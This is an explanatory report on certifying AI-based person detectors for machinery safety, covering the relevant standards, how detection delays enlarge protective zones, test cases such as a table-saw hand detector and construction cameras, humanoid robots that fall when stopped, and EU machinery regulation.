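The standard IEC 62998-1 deals with this gap more directly. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery*, it covers how dependably a sensor detects people and how the environment affects detection, and it links its performance classes to PL and SIL. For example, a TÜV Italia certificate for one safety sensor lists performance class D beside PL d and SIL 2. A new version of the standard is in draft.

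### How late detection enlarges the zone

A machine has to stop before a person can reach it. The required separation is the person's speed times the total stopping time, plus the distance the robot travels and an allowance for errors in the measured positions. Kurzidem and colleagues use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

Suppose a mobile robot drives at 1.5 m/s, needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², which takes one second. The table compares immediate detection with detection half a second later:

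| Part of the distance | Immediate detection | Half a second later |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.92 m | 2.72 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.30 m | 1.05 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.75 m | 0.75 m |
| Position uncertainty | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 3.17 m | 4.72 m |

If the robot needs this distance on all sides, the half-second delay more than doubles the zone's area. In a narrow aisle, the robot would stop almost constantly. Driving at 0.5 m/s instead would reduce the distance to 2.3 metres, even with the late detection.

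For a fixed arm, the robot's movement is how far the arm can travel towards the person before it stops. The speed of the person's hands also matters, and Kurzidem and colleagues assume it is at most 2 m/s.

A certified scanner has a specified maximum response time, but a detector's delay depends on the person's clothing, posture and background. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the delay exceeds the value they used to set the zone.

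### AI systems that have passed an assessment

The best-documented example is a hand-detection system on a table saw from the German company Altendorf. A camera films the area around the blade, and when an AI model detects a hand too close, the saw lowers the blade under the table within a fraction of a second. The saw also won't start unless the camera recognises both of the operator's hands. IFA (2024), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, tested the system with different skin colours, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand positions.

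The system passed, but IFA classified it as an assistance system instead of a protective device. A protective device would need proof that the model recognises every hand in every work situation, which IFA considers impossible with machine learning. The saw therefore still needs its ordinary blade guard. Altendorf Group lists performance level c, hand speeds of up to 2 m/s and adequate hand detection as separate conditions for the certification, so the detector had to be tested in addition to meeting the performance level.

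No sensor detects everything, but a tester can check a conventional sensor with an object of the smallest size it must detect. For a neural network that recognises hands, there is no similar test object to represent the hardest hand to recognise.

NeuraSafe, an AI camera from the Czech company Invanta, can stop a machine, or prevent it from starting, when a person is in a critical zone. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced the camera's certification to SIL 1 under EN 61508, a general standard for functional safety. Technický týdeník's *NeuraSafe ochrání s pomocí AI životy na automatizovaných pracovištích* attributes the certification to TÜV. Neither article gives a miss rate or the test conditions, so they don't show how the assessor dealt with people the camera failed to detect.

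exida certified that Sonair's ultrasonic sensor detects people, body parts or hazardous objects above a stated size in a protective zone and triggers a safe state. Unlike a vision model, the sensor doesn't have to recognise people, so an unusual coat or posture can't make it assign the wrong class, but the robot will also stop for boxes. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* quotes the company's claim that the sensor covers 180 by 180 degrees and detects obstacles at all heights, which would remove the blind spots of a flat scanner.

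### Workers who crouch, lie down or are partly hidden

Cameras on construction machines usually warn the driver instead of stopping the machine. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) set out how to test these cameras. A person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. In at least ten more positions, a cover hides about a third of the standing person's body. The system has to detect the person every time, within 300 milliseconds. It must never mistake a cylinder about the size of a barrel for a person, even with a vest on it.

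The part of the test in which people are not hidden from view requires at least 86 combinations of position, pose and clothing. A system with a 1% chance of missing the person in each combination, independently of the others, would pass all 86 about 42% of the time. The test uses a stationary machine, excludes heavy rain, dust and fog, and includes nobody lying down. It therefore doesn't cover a worker who has collapsed behind an excavator and can't move out of the way. LUIS, a German camera maker, reports that the construction industry's accident insurer certified its AI camera in March 2025, before the current version of these principles took effect.

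Published miss rates for people lying on the floor are hard to find. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025), which describes a camera that detects people by the light their clothing reflects, warns that neural networks may miss a person whose typical shape isn't visible. However, the camera would also detect clothes on a rack.

Reflective clothing can help or hinder detection. Two of the three cars in the American night tests did not slow down for a mannequin with reflective strips, but *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports that a lidar on an orchard vehicle worked well at detecting high-visibility vests within 4 metres. The lidar relied on the reflective strips, so it failed when they were hidden. A separate image classifier for camera images seemed to work on test data but did less well in the orchard, while a network that outlines each person performed well. A workplace test should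 therefore include the clothing worn at the site, with and without the strips covered, as well as people lying down.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes most machines safe, but a humanoid robot that loses power while walking falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

In the Siemens cell, interrupting the light curtain triggers a radio command telling a Unitree G1 humanoid to stop. The robot must keep its balance as it stops, and it may have one foot in the air when the command arrives. The components outside the robot can reach PL e, but the balancing software runs on a computer without a safety rating, so Ding and colleagues claim no performance level for the complete stop. The cell measures only about 3 by 1.5 metres, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers the shorter distance in 0.94 seconds.

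Ding and colleagues also describe another team's neural network, which predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely so that it can intervene in time. The network gives a probability instead of a guarantee, so it raises the same problem of proof as a person detector.

### Standards in 2026

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards* notes that the new edition includes earlier guidance on collaborative robots and now refers to "collaborative applications". The change makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a knife.

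Kurzidem and colleagues found that machinery standards mostly require AI to be as safe as conventional software but give little advice on how to show that it is. The team took its development process from the road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800. A more general document on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still unfinished in April 2026.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, but BSI explains that it excludes robots that must actively keep their balance. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. An ISO committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard should be finished in mid-2028.

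### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* shows that a 2023 correction moved the date from 14 January, and that the 2026 Omnibus left it unchanged.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A camera that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a detector with fixed weights, such as the one on the saw, also fits, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves by itself. A manufacturer who assumes that such a detector is exempt risks a dispute with the authorities.

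Under the Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

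Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards and can injure or kill workers when it fails. The new law does require a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, whose rules for AI in products would not have applied before August 2028 either. But if the Commission misses that deadline, machine makers will not have to meet either set of requirements.
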